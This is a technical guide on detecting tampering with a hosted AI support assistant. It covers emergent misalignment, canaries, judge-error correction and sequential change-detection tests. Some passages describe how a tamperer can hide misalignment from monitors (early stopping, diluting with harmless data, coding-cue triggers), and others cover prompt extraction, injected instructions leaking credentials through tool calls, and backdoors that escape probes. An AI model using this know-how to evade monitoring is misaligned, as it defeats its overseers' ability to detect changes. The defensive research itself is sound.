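Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and misalignment. Their largest model was far below the 200 billion parameters at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect, so both results may be right. Domingues and colleagues found the largest effect in Ministral-3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. That model also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

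Emergent misalignment helps with monitoring because the team doesn't have to guess the tamperer's goal. If the shop's contractor had filled the support chats with dangerous advice about assembling wardrobes, questions about money or politics might reveal it. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, misalignment weakens as prompts become less similar to the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that the kind of task matters more than the subject: when tutoring in other subjects, models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more than models trained on bad critiques. The shop's general probes should therefore mostly be customer requests for advice, on a wide range of subjects.

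A tamperer can also suppress the effect. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill before its general answers became measurably worse, so stopping the training early would have hidden the change. Mixing in harmless data can also hide it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate reached 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the training data, and even a mixture with 20% insecure code gave 22.3%.

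Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave on prompts with coding cues after training on 10,000 harmless examples, so this suppression should not count as proof that a model has been repaired.

Emergent misalignment can also arise by accident, for example if a team trains a model on old support chats full of wrong advice. This may be less common than the experiments suggest, because their training data was mostly synthetic. With natural, human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

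### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Many of these rates are so low that the judge's error rate could exceed them. Judges also differ widely in how much they flag. Of 100 harmful answers, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21, two other classifiers flagged 17 and 27, and Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge flagged all of them. Schreiber and Goldstein had two model judges score the same 100 completions, and the judges' agreement was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their main judge gave the same score 94% of the time when it repeated the task, but that doesn't show the scores were correct.

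Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. The table shows what it would flag in 10,000 of the assistant's answers if 0.5% were harmful, and if that rate doubled to 1%.

| | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 100 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 199 | 198 |
| All flags | 244 | 288 |
| Flagged rate | 2.44% | 2.88% |
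| Share of flags that are false | 82% | 69% |

About four flags in five are false at first, and twice as much harm raises the flagged rate by less than half a percentage point. In general, if p is the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the flagged rate q is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction

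p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q at 2.88%, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of s and f. To estimate them, people have to label a sample of answers, including many that the judge did not flag. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 500 harmless answers, the best estimate of f is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the flagged rate is 2.44%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.5%.

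These error rates also have to stay constant. If the shop starts selling kitchen knives and the judge's false flags rise from 2% to 2.5%, the flagged rate goes to 2.94% with no extra harm, a bigger rise than doubling the true rate causes.

The correction also doesn't make a small change easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the team would need about 21,000 answers from before the change and 21,000 from after it. With a perfect judge, it would need about 4,700 from each period. If people read every flagged answer and make no mistakes, the doubling raises the number of confirmed cases per 10,000 answers from 45 to 90, and about 5,200 answers from each period are enough. Richter and colleagues' toxicity scores have the same problem.

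### Leaks and canaries

Exact comparison avoids most judge errors when a team tests for leaks, but what a leak indicates depends on where the data was. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that leaks from weights, prompts, document stores, memories and tool outputs need different defences. These leaks also point to problems in different parts of the system.

A leaked system prompt is the weakest evidence of tampering, because users can often get an uncompromised model to reveal it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume users may recover the prompt and to keep secrets out of it. Still, if the leaked text includes the discount-code instruction from the earlier example, which is not in the approved prompt, the shop may have found the tampering. The shop should ask for the prompt several times and in different ways, since a model can misquote its prompt or invent one.

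Training data can leak because models memorise some of it, especially sequences that are rare, duplicated or over-represented. Uncompromised models do this too. But if the host's general model starts to reproduce the shop's private support chats, the host has probably trained it on them, perhaps without permission.

When an assistant gives one customer another's address, the cause is more likely to be in the surrounding system than in the model's weights. The assistant may have searched documents the recipient had no right to see, stored one person's details in memory shared between customers, or received the wrong conversation because of a fault in the serving software. The team should check access rights and logs before it tests the model.

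Credentials can leak through tool calls without appearing in any answer. An assistant that can read a password and open web addresses could put the password in an address it opens, while the customer sees only a reply about delivery. A monitor that checks only the answers would miss this, so the team also has to scan the arguments of every tool call. The cause could be a tampered tool or an instruction injected into an uncompromised system.

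A canary is a unique string or credential that a team plants where only a leak would expose it. The shop could put one random string in its system prompt, another in a policy document marked as internal, and a third in the record of an invented customer. Each canary is planted in only one place, so its appearance in an output shows where the leak began. The shop could also plant a password that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. This alarm works even if the password leaked in a conversation that the monitor didn't cover.

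One confirmed canary is stronger evidence than a small rise in a score. With the judge described above, 1,000 answers produce about 24 flags on average, and about 15% of runs produce 30 or more by chance. A canary of 16 random letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values, so an accidental match is practically impossible. The team must still confirm that the string did not come from the probe itself, from a colleague who pasted it into a chat, or from a security scanner that tried the password.

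However, a canary in the output proves that there was a leak, but not that the weights were altered. The false manager from the earlier example could extract the system prompt's canary from a healthy assistant. The canary is stronger evidence of a compromise if it appears in reply to an ordinary question about sofas, or if extraction probes that used to fail now obtain it. Exact matching also misses a canary that the model has translated, reversed or encoded, so the software should look for common transformations. Tampering that does not leak confidential data, such as biasing advice about mattresses, will not expose a canary.

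### Falling performance

Accuracy is the easiest kind of performance to measure, because a fixed set of questions with known answers needs no model judge. Guo and colleagues used several such sets alongside their harmful requests. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%:

| Training on harmless Alpaca examples | Attack success rate | MMLU accuracy |
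|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, adapter only | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter only | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Changing all the weights damaged both refusals and knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the model did little better than guessing, which any accuracy test would have caught. The adapters are more worrying because the one trained on 5,000 examples lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points while raising the attack success rate sevenfold. The adapter trained on 100 examples would have triggered neither alarm. These figures are averages over two runs on one small model, and the amount of damage probably depends on the training settings.

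The effects of quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, tend to be harder to see. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, so converting from 16 bits to 4 introduces many small rounding errors across the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that quantised versions can perform worse, but that benchmark scores alone cannot expose a covert substitution.

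Sample size is one reason. A team needs roughly 200 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13.6-point fall in the table, with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a one-point fall caused by quantisation would take about 34,000 per version. If both versions answer the same questions and only one is right on 5% of them, about 3,900 questions are enough, but that is still a large daily test for a shop.

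Other measures of performance are cheaper because they come with ordinary traffic:

- The share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses can rise after a compromise, but also after a safety update or the addition of a guard model. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the average refusal rate over all test items fell by 6.3 points in one model and rose by 3.8 in another, so tampering has no typical direction.
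- Answer length is easy to count and reacts to a changed model or system prompt. It also reacts to a new limit on tokens, or to customers asking longer questions.
- Tool errors, such as a refund call without an order number, can mean that a weaker model is answering. They can equally mean that someone changed the refund tool and did not update its description.
- Latency may fall if the host switches to a smaller model and rise if someone inserts an extra processing step, but network problems and busy servers move it every day.

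The team should measure these on fixed probes as well as live traffic, because customers behave differently during a sale. Even a clear fall in quality may not come from an attack. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's own serving systems made its models' answers worse.

Lower performance can also make harm harder to detect. Average coherence fell in all eight models that Domingues and colleagues studied, by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B, and their benchmark excludes incoherent answers from its misalignment rates. That is sensible for research on misalignment, but a monitor that drops garbled answers without reporting them could discard the clearest sign of a change. Qi and colleagues also found that longer training did not always raise the harmfulness rate, probably because the model became too weak to answer harmful requests well.

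A narrow compromise may have no effect on performance. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness that did not mention fish or the sea.

No single signal can therefore identify a compromise, but each one suggests where to look next:

| Signal | Compromises that can cause it | Innocent explanations | Next check |
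|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers to fixed requests | Fine-tuning that removes refusals, altered system prompt, swapped model | Harmless fine-tuning, new system prompt, change in the judge | Have people read the flags, then repeat the probes on the reference copy |
| Malicious answers to unrelated questions | Poisoned fine-tuning data, altered weights | Poor-quality training data, loss of coherence | Compare with the model before fine-tuning, using probes that resemble the training data |
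| System prompt disclosed | Added or changed instructions | Successful extraction from a healthy model | Compare the leaked text with the approved prompt |
| Private training data in answers | Unauthorised training on customers' data | Ordinary memorisation | Check which training runs had access to the data |
| Another user's data in answers | Tampered memory, document store or serving software | Wrong access rights, software fault | Trace the data through retrieval, memory and session logs |
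| Canary credential used | Tampered tool, injected instructions that persist | One-off injection, security scan, careless employee | Identify where that canary was planted and who tried it |
| Lower accuracy | Fine-tuning of all weights, swapped or quantised model, damaged memory | Announced update, serving fault, changed settings | Put the same questions to the host and the reference copy |
| More refusals, or a change in answer length or latency | Altered system prompt, swapped model, inserted software | Safety update, token limit, heavy load, different customers | Repeat fixed probes at several times of day |
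| More tool errors | Swapped model, tampered tool | Changed tool interface | Replay saved calls against the approved version of the tool |

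## Testing for a shift in behaviour as answers arrive

The furniture shop's team collects new answers every day and wants to know each time whether the assistant has changed. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single check on a fixed number of answers. If the assistant stays the same for 30 days and the team runs an independent test each day with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

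Testing all the answers collected so far every day doesn't solve the problem. The false alarm probability rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but a team that never stops testing is certain to get one eventually. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about this practice to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception. A later statistician called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

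The effect can be large in AI monitoring. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a judge model repeatedly rescore items that people had labelled, and looked for changes in the gap between its scores and theirs. Even when the judge had not changed, a standard test at the 5% level, rerun on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrived, raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. On the first dataset, a betting test of the kind described below raised a false alarm in 3% of runs, within its permitted 10%.

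The team could make each daily test stricter. With a significance level of 5%/30, or about 0.17%, the chance of any false alarm in the month is at most 5%. But the team must then fix the number of tests in advance, and each test needs about twice as many answers to detect the same change.

### How many answers a single test needs

Even one test can need a lot of answers. If p₁ is the baseline rate of harmful answers and p₂ the rate the team wants to be able to detect, the number of answers needed from each of the two periods is approximately

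n = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here α is the false alarm rate, β is the chance of missing the change, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

A rise from 1% to 2% then needs 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.01², or about 2,300 answers from each period. A rise from 1% to 1.1% needs about 163,000, because the difference is a tenth as large and the formula divides by its square. At 200 probes a day, the team could collect 2,300 answers in 12 days, but 163,000 would take more than two years.

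The fixed number is also wasteful when the change is large. If half of the assistant's answers suddenly became harmful, the team could detect the change with far fewer than 2,300 answers. With a sequential test, the team can check the evidence after each answer and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

### Testing by betting

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the model has changed. The gambler starts with one unit of money and places a bet before seeing each answer, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. All the money carries over from one answer to the next. If the model is unchanged, no strategy can make the gambler's money grow on average, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

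Stopping at a lucky moment doesn't spoil this. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains, a clever choice of when to quit cannot turn a fair game into a favourable one. The precise result is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If W_t is the wealth after t answers and nothing has changed, then

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%. Likewise, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every answer, raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, and keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5% however long the test runs. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process.

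Suppose the shop knows that 1% of the healthy assistant's answers to its probes are harmful, and it wants to detect a rise to 3%. After each answer, the software multiplies the wealth by the probability of that result at 3% divided by its probability at 1%:

- A harmful answer multiplies the wealth by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.
- A clean answer multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

If the rate is still 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. The shop should draw each probe at random from its set, because the calculation assumes that the next answer always has a 1% chance of being harmful.

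Logarithms make the growth of the wealth easier to calculate because they turn multiplication into addition. If the rate has risen to 3%, each probe adds an average of 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln 0.98, or about 0.013, to the logarithm of the wealth. The threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the wealth reaches it after roughly 230 probes. The true average is somewhat higher because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Single runs vary a lot. Three harmful answers in the first 17 probes would cause an alarm, as would five in the first 127 or seven in the first 237.

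According to Ramdas and colleagues, this ratio of probabilities makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest in expectation when both rates are known. But the shop will not know the new rate in advance, and a bet on 3% detects smaller changes poorly. If the true rate rises only to 2%, the alarm takes about 1,500 probes. If it rises to less than about 1.8%, the wealth tends to shrink even though the model has changed.

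A simple remedy is to divide the starting money between several bets, for instance on rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, and add up the results. The total is still a fair bet. In the worst case, the 3% bet has to multiply its third of the money by 60 without help from the others. That takes about 310 probes instead of 230, a small increase for a test that covers a wider range of changes.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a team can use a threshold below 1/α by committing to a maximum number of answers instead of keeping the option to continue forever, though it might lose control of false alarms if it then continues past that maximum.

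### Detection delay and CUSUM

The detection delay is the number of probes divided by the rate at which the team sends them. Sending 230 probes takes 11.5 hours at 20 an hour, but at 20 a day it takes 11.5 days, during which a compromised assistant could approve many refunds.

These figures assume that the compromise happened just as the test began. While the assistant is healthy, the gambler usually loses money. After 1,000 probes with the expected ten harmful answers, the gambler's wealth would be about 0.0001. If someone then tampered with the assistant, that wealth would have to grow by a factor of 200,000 to reach 20, which would take about 930 probes. This delay grows with the time the assistant was healthy before the compromise.

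The classical remedy is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it in a form close to the betting test:

M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

L_n is the same ratio as before, so in the shop's example it is 3 for a harmful answer and 0.98 for a clean one. If the running total has fallen below 1, the software resets it to 1 before multiplying. A long healthy period therefore can't push the total far below 1 and delay the detection of a later shift.

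The reset changes what the threshold guarantees. A CUSUM monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians measure its average run length, the average number of probes before the first false alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 probes, which is useless. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000, and the monitor then needs about 700 probes to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. The table converts these figures into time.

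| Probe rate | Betting test, change at the start | Betting test, change after 1,000 healthy probes | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Guaranteed average time to a CUSUM false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 11.5 days | 46 days | 35 days | 500 days |
| 200 a day | 28 hours | 4.6 days | 3.5 days | 50 days |
| 20 an hour | 11.5 hours | 46 hours | 35 hours | 21 days |
| 200 an hour | 70 minutes | 4.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 2 days |

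At 200 probes an hour, a false alarm every two days would probably be too frequent. Raising the threshold tenfold would increase the guaranteed average time between false alarms to 21 days and add less than an hour to the detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

CUSUM seems the better choice for a permanent monitor, because a team that runs it for years can tolerate an occasional false alarm but not a detection delay that keeps growing. The betting test's lifetime guarantee suits an audit with a definite start. The team could also start a new betting test every month, but each new test adds a chance of a false alarm. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which uses such tests to monitor social media posts about ChatGPT, notes that their levels must follow a suitable schedule. For instance, levels of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on never add up to more than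 5%, although each test is less sensitive than the one before.

Shin and colleagues note that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length if both the old and new distributions are known. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of change detection for deployed language models, but the distributions of their answers are rarely known. In Li's experiments, a related classical test, with its threshold set on 60 runs without a change, kept false alarms within the permitted 10%. However, it detected a subtle change of judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test. This is one comparison in a single-author preprint, and the result may reflect that particular classical test more than CUSUM in general.

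### An auditing test that learns its bets

The shop example depends on knowing the baseline rate exactly. If the healthy rate is really 1.3%, the average factor is 1.006 instead of 1, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The auditing test that Richter and colleagues presented in 2025 avoids this problem by sending the same prompts to the trusted model and the current one. It also learns what to bet on, so nobody has to guess the size or form of the change.

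The test starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Send a new prompt to both models and score both answers between 0 and 1. Call the trusted model's score b and the present model's score b′.
2. Feed both scores to φ, a small neural network trained only on earlier scores. Its output always lies strictly between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerated amount of change.
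4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue.

The network learns to give high values to scores typical of the trusted model and low values to scores typical of the present one. Suppose it gives 0.2 to a toxicity score of 0.05 and −0.2 to a score of 0.6. If the trusted model's answer scores 0.05 and the present model's scores 0.6, then with ε at zero the wealth grows by 40%. If the scores are swapped, it shrinks by 40%. Two models with the same score distribution produce both cases equally often, so the average factor is 1. The limits on φ keep the factor above zero, so a single bet can't reduce the wealth to zero. The order of the steps also matters, because if the network were trained on the new scores first, the bet could rely on hindsight.

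The paper measures the size of a change by what it calls the neural net distance, the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted type could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator in step 3 averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. Tolerated changes therefore can't make the wealth grow on average, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

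If the distance is greater than ε, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability 1, but only if the network keeps finding sufficiently profitable bets. The proof doesn't establish how many prompts that takes, so the evidence on speed comes from experiments.

### Toxicity and translation experiments

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, with ε at zero and a 5% limit on false alarms. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models (Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Gemma-1.1-7b-it) on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. A public classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of a standard set of prompts.

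The test was run 48 times on each altered version, with up to 2,000 prompts. It detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama3 versions closest to the original. Detecting heavier alterations took fewer prompts, often only a few hundred.

False alarms were measured by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. Each of the ten altered Llama3 versions was also compared with itself. Nine produced no false alarms, and one produced them in two of 24 runs (8%), which could easily be chance.

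Another experiment compared the betting test with a repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions. The repeated test, run after every 25 prompts, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two models and none for the third. The betting test gave false alarms in 4.2% of runs for one model and none for the others. With 24 runs per model, these differences amount to only one or two runs, so this experiment alone is weak evidence. The theory and Li's much larger error rates are stronger evidence.

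The next experiment allowed some change in behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code, and ran the test 24 times per model with up to 4,000 prompts. All five models had become more toxic. With a small tolerance, the test detected all five in every run. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached a model's estimated distance from the original. The most toxic model, trained on a mixture that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version of Llama3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

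The translation experiment compared Llama3-8B-Instruct with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on English-French and English-Spanish translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama3's translations with a simple prompt and its translations with a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised Llama3's average BLEU from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test detected the difference between the two models in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

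The same procedure gave a different result with larger models. Llama3-70B-Instruct had an average score of 0.079 with the simple prompt and 0.121 with examples, and Aya-23-35B averaged 0.123. The tolerance was 0.0604, and the test found no significant difference between Llama3 with the simple prompt and Aya in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Aya's average was more than 50% higher than Llama3's with the simple prompt, but adding examples had raised Llama3's average by nearly as much, so the difference was within the tolerance.

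In all these experiments, the present model already differed from the trusted one at the first prompt. If a host swapped the model after months of normal operation, the network would have learned mostly from answers from before the swap and could take longer to adapt. The reported prompt counts are therefore a better guide to how many prompts a new audit would need than to how long a permanent monitor would take to detect a change.

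### Choosing the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, a test that runs long enough will probably detect even a slight difference in the host's temperature setting. Zero makes sense when the team controls the settings on both sides and allows no change.

Otherwise, the team can measure how much variation it is prepared to accept. In the toxicity experiment, Richter and colleagues set their smallest tolerance, 0.0038, by comparing Llama3 with itself at different sampling settings, including temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2. The shop could do the same with its reference copy, across the range of settings its contract with the host allows.

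The tolerance strongly affects how much evidence the test needs, because it reduces the wealth at every prompt. Over 100 prompts, a tolerance of 0.0072 divides the wealth by about 2, while a tolerance of 0.0604 divides it by about 420, and the bets must make up this loss just to break even. In the test with the larger translation models, the tolerance was based on a change as large as the ones the test was meant to detect, which teams should avoid.

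The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the altered Llama3 versions, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used the whole set of toxicity prompts. They therefore estimate it with about as much data as the test will have, which is practical but approximate. At two tolerance settings, one of the five fine-tuned models set off three false alarms in 24 runs, or 12.5%. This could be chance, since a true rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms about 12% of the time, but it could also be that the tolerance was based on too low an estimate.

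### A trusted reference and a relevant score

Using the shop's copy of the published weights as the trusted model roughly doubles the number of model calls. However, because the same judge scores both sets of answers, a stricter judge affects both sets of scores and is less likely to be mistaken for a change in the assistant. Random judge errors mainly delay detection. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

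A customer of a closed model has no such copy and must rely on answers saved while the model was trusted. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this case in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. It compares each new item with the average over a small saved set, bets that a shift has occurred, and accumulates the evidence with a statistic related to CUSUM. The formal guarantee on false alarms holds only in the limit as the saved set grows, though 30 saved items were enough in their experiments. The bets must not depend on the saved items, because a bet fitted to quirks of those items could win even without a shift.

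The score must also reflect the behaviour that changed. A toxicity score probably won't move if the assistant starts politely approving forbidden refunds. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off in which narrow measures quickly detect the change they were built for but miss others, while broad measures cover more changes but are less sensitive. Richter and colleagues' network can take several scores at once when ε is zero. If each score needs its own tolerance, they suggest running separate tests and correcting for the number of tests.

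In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on only one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected the drop, but a test on the pooled scores never did. Suppose the shop has ten equally common categories of probe, and the harmful rate rises from 1% to 3% in one of them. The overall rate rises only to 1.2%, and even the best possible bet on the pooled results would need nearly 16,000 probes to detect the change. With ten separate tests, each needs a threshold of 200 to keep the total false alarm probability at 5%. The test for the affected category reaches that threshold after about 400 probes in that category, or 4,000 in total.

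Splitting the probes into smaller categories doesn't help if no probe brings out the altered behaviour. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. If no probe contains the trigger, the test's wealth may have no tendency to grow, however many probes the team sends.

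## Detecting that the model itself has changed from small output differences

The tests in the previous section track a chosen score, such as toxicity. A team can avoid choosing a score by testing for any difference in the model's output, however harmless it looks. Fine-tuning usually shifts all the weights a little, so it can change answers unrelated to the tamperer's aim. If the furniture shop's contractor trained the model to praise a mattress brand, the training may also have changed the first word of its reply to the letter "x".

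An alarm from such a test doesn't show whether the model became worse, and an ordinary software update can cause one too.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The simplest test is to send the same request every day and compare the answers character by character. This doesn't work at any temperature above zero, because random sampling can change the answers even when the model is the same. At temperature zero, the answers can still vary because of rounding.

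Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. In a model server, the order can depend on how many requests share a batch. Chauvin and colleagues point to software that removes this dependence, but the host has to install it.

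These rounding errors matter most when two tokens have almost the same score, because a tiny error then determines which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Comparing outputs exactly therefore raises false alarms. It also misses real changes that leave the most likely token in place, as in the earlier example where tampering made a denied request more likely.

The alternative is to collect several answers from each period and test, often with a permutation test, whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The software measures the distance between the two sets, shuffles all the answers into two random groups, and measures the distance again. After many shuffles, it computes the p-value, the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the real distance should be typical of the shuffled ones.

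A permutation test doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution, but the two sets must be comparable. If the shop collects its baseline at night and its new answers at noon, a busier server could produce a difference even if the model hasn't changed.

### Comparing samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat the problem as a two-sample test on the returned text. Their test, which needs no log probabilities, uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two answers are. If y and y′ are answers from the baseline and z and z′ are answers from the present model, then

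MMD² = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

If the two models are the same, their answers resemble each other as much as answers from a single model do, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose that a model describes a sofa as "blue" or "grey" with equal probability, and that after tampering it says "blue" 80% of the time. Let the kernel k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The average of k is 0.5 for pairs of answers from the original model, 0.68 for pairs from the tampered model, and 0.5 for pairs with one answer from each, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For longer answers, the test uses a Hamming kernel, which compares two texts position by position.

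Comparing positions makes the test sensitive to formatting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* applied the test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service and reported a difference in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

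*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer other companies' models. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from the official models on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. The paper cautions that passing the test shows only that a service matched the official model on the prompts tested.

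### One letter in, one token out

A test that uses log probabilities needs far fewer answers than one that uses text alone. Chauvin and colleagues probe the model with the letter "x", and it returns a single token along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates.

They repeat the request ten times in each period and average each candidate's log probability. If ā_i is the average for token i in the baseline, b̄_i is the later average, and n is the number of different tokens seen, the statistic is

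S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

A permutation test then gives the p-value. When a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the software uses the lowest log probability in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.

In the support assistant's toy vocabulary of four actions, raising the score for denial from −1.0 to 0 gives S = 0.27. The log probability of denial rises by 0.97, and the other three fall by 0.03 each because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

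To measure how small a change their test can detect, the researchers built the TinyChange benchmark. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, training an adapter, setting some weights to zero (pruning) or adding random noise. The smallest fine-tuning change is one step on one example. The examples are real conversations with GPT-4. The researchers expected training on them to be hard to detect because the tested models already write in a similar way. They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the probes with random requests to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

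They scored each method by its AUC, which measures how well it separates changed from unchanged models across all thresholds, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the model equality test at temperature 1 scored 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so their order is uncertain. Log probability tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

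The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a monitor on that budget needs ten hours to collect ten new answers. Ten requests every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year. Longer prompts hardly helped, as the AUC differed by about 0.01 between the shortest prompt and one of 33 tokens.

Every method had difficulty detecting adapters. In the smallest model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. Real adapters may be easier to detect, because TinyChange uses very small training steps. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* used a learning rate 100 times as high in its adapter experiments, and its test detected the change within one pass over 500 examples.

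### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most hosts do not return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recover much of the same sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time.

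The mathematical result behind B3IT is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) × hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ(p) J_z h

Here τ is the temperature and h is the direction in which someone has moved the weights. J_z describes how each token's score responds to the weights, so J_z h is the effect of the tampering on the scores. Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of the sampled token, which describes how much the output varies between requests.

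With only two tokens, this simplifies to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / τ²

where p is the probability of one token and d is the rate at which the tampering changes the gap between their scores. For small changes, the number of answers that the best possible test needs is inversely proportional to SNR². Four times the SNR² therefore means a quarter of the answers.

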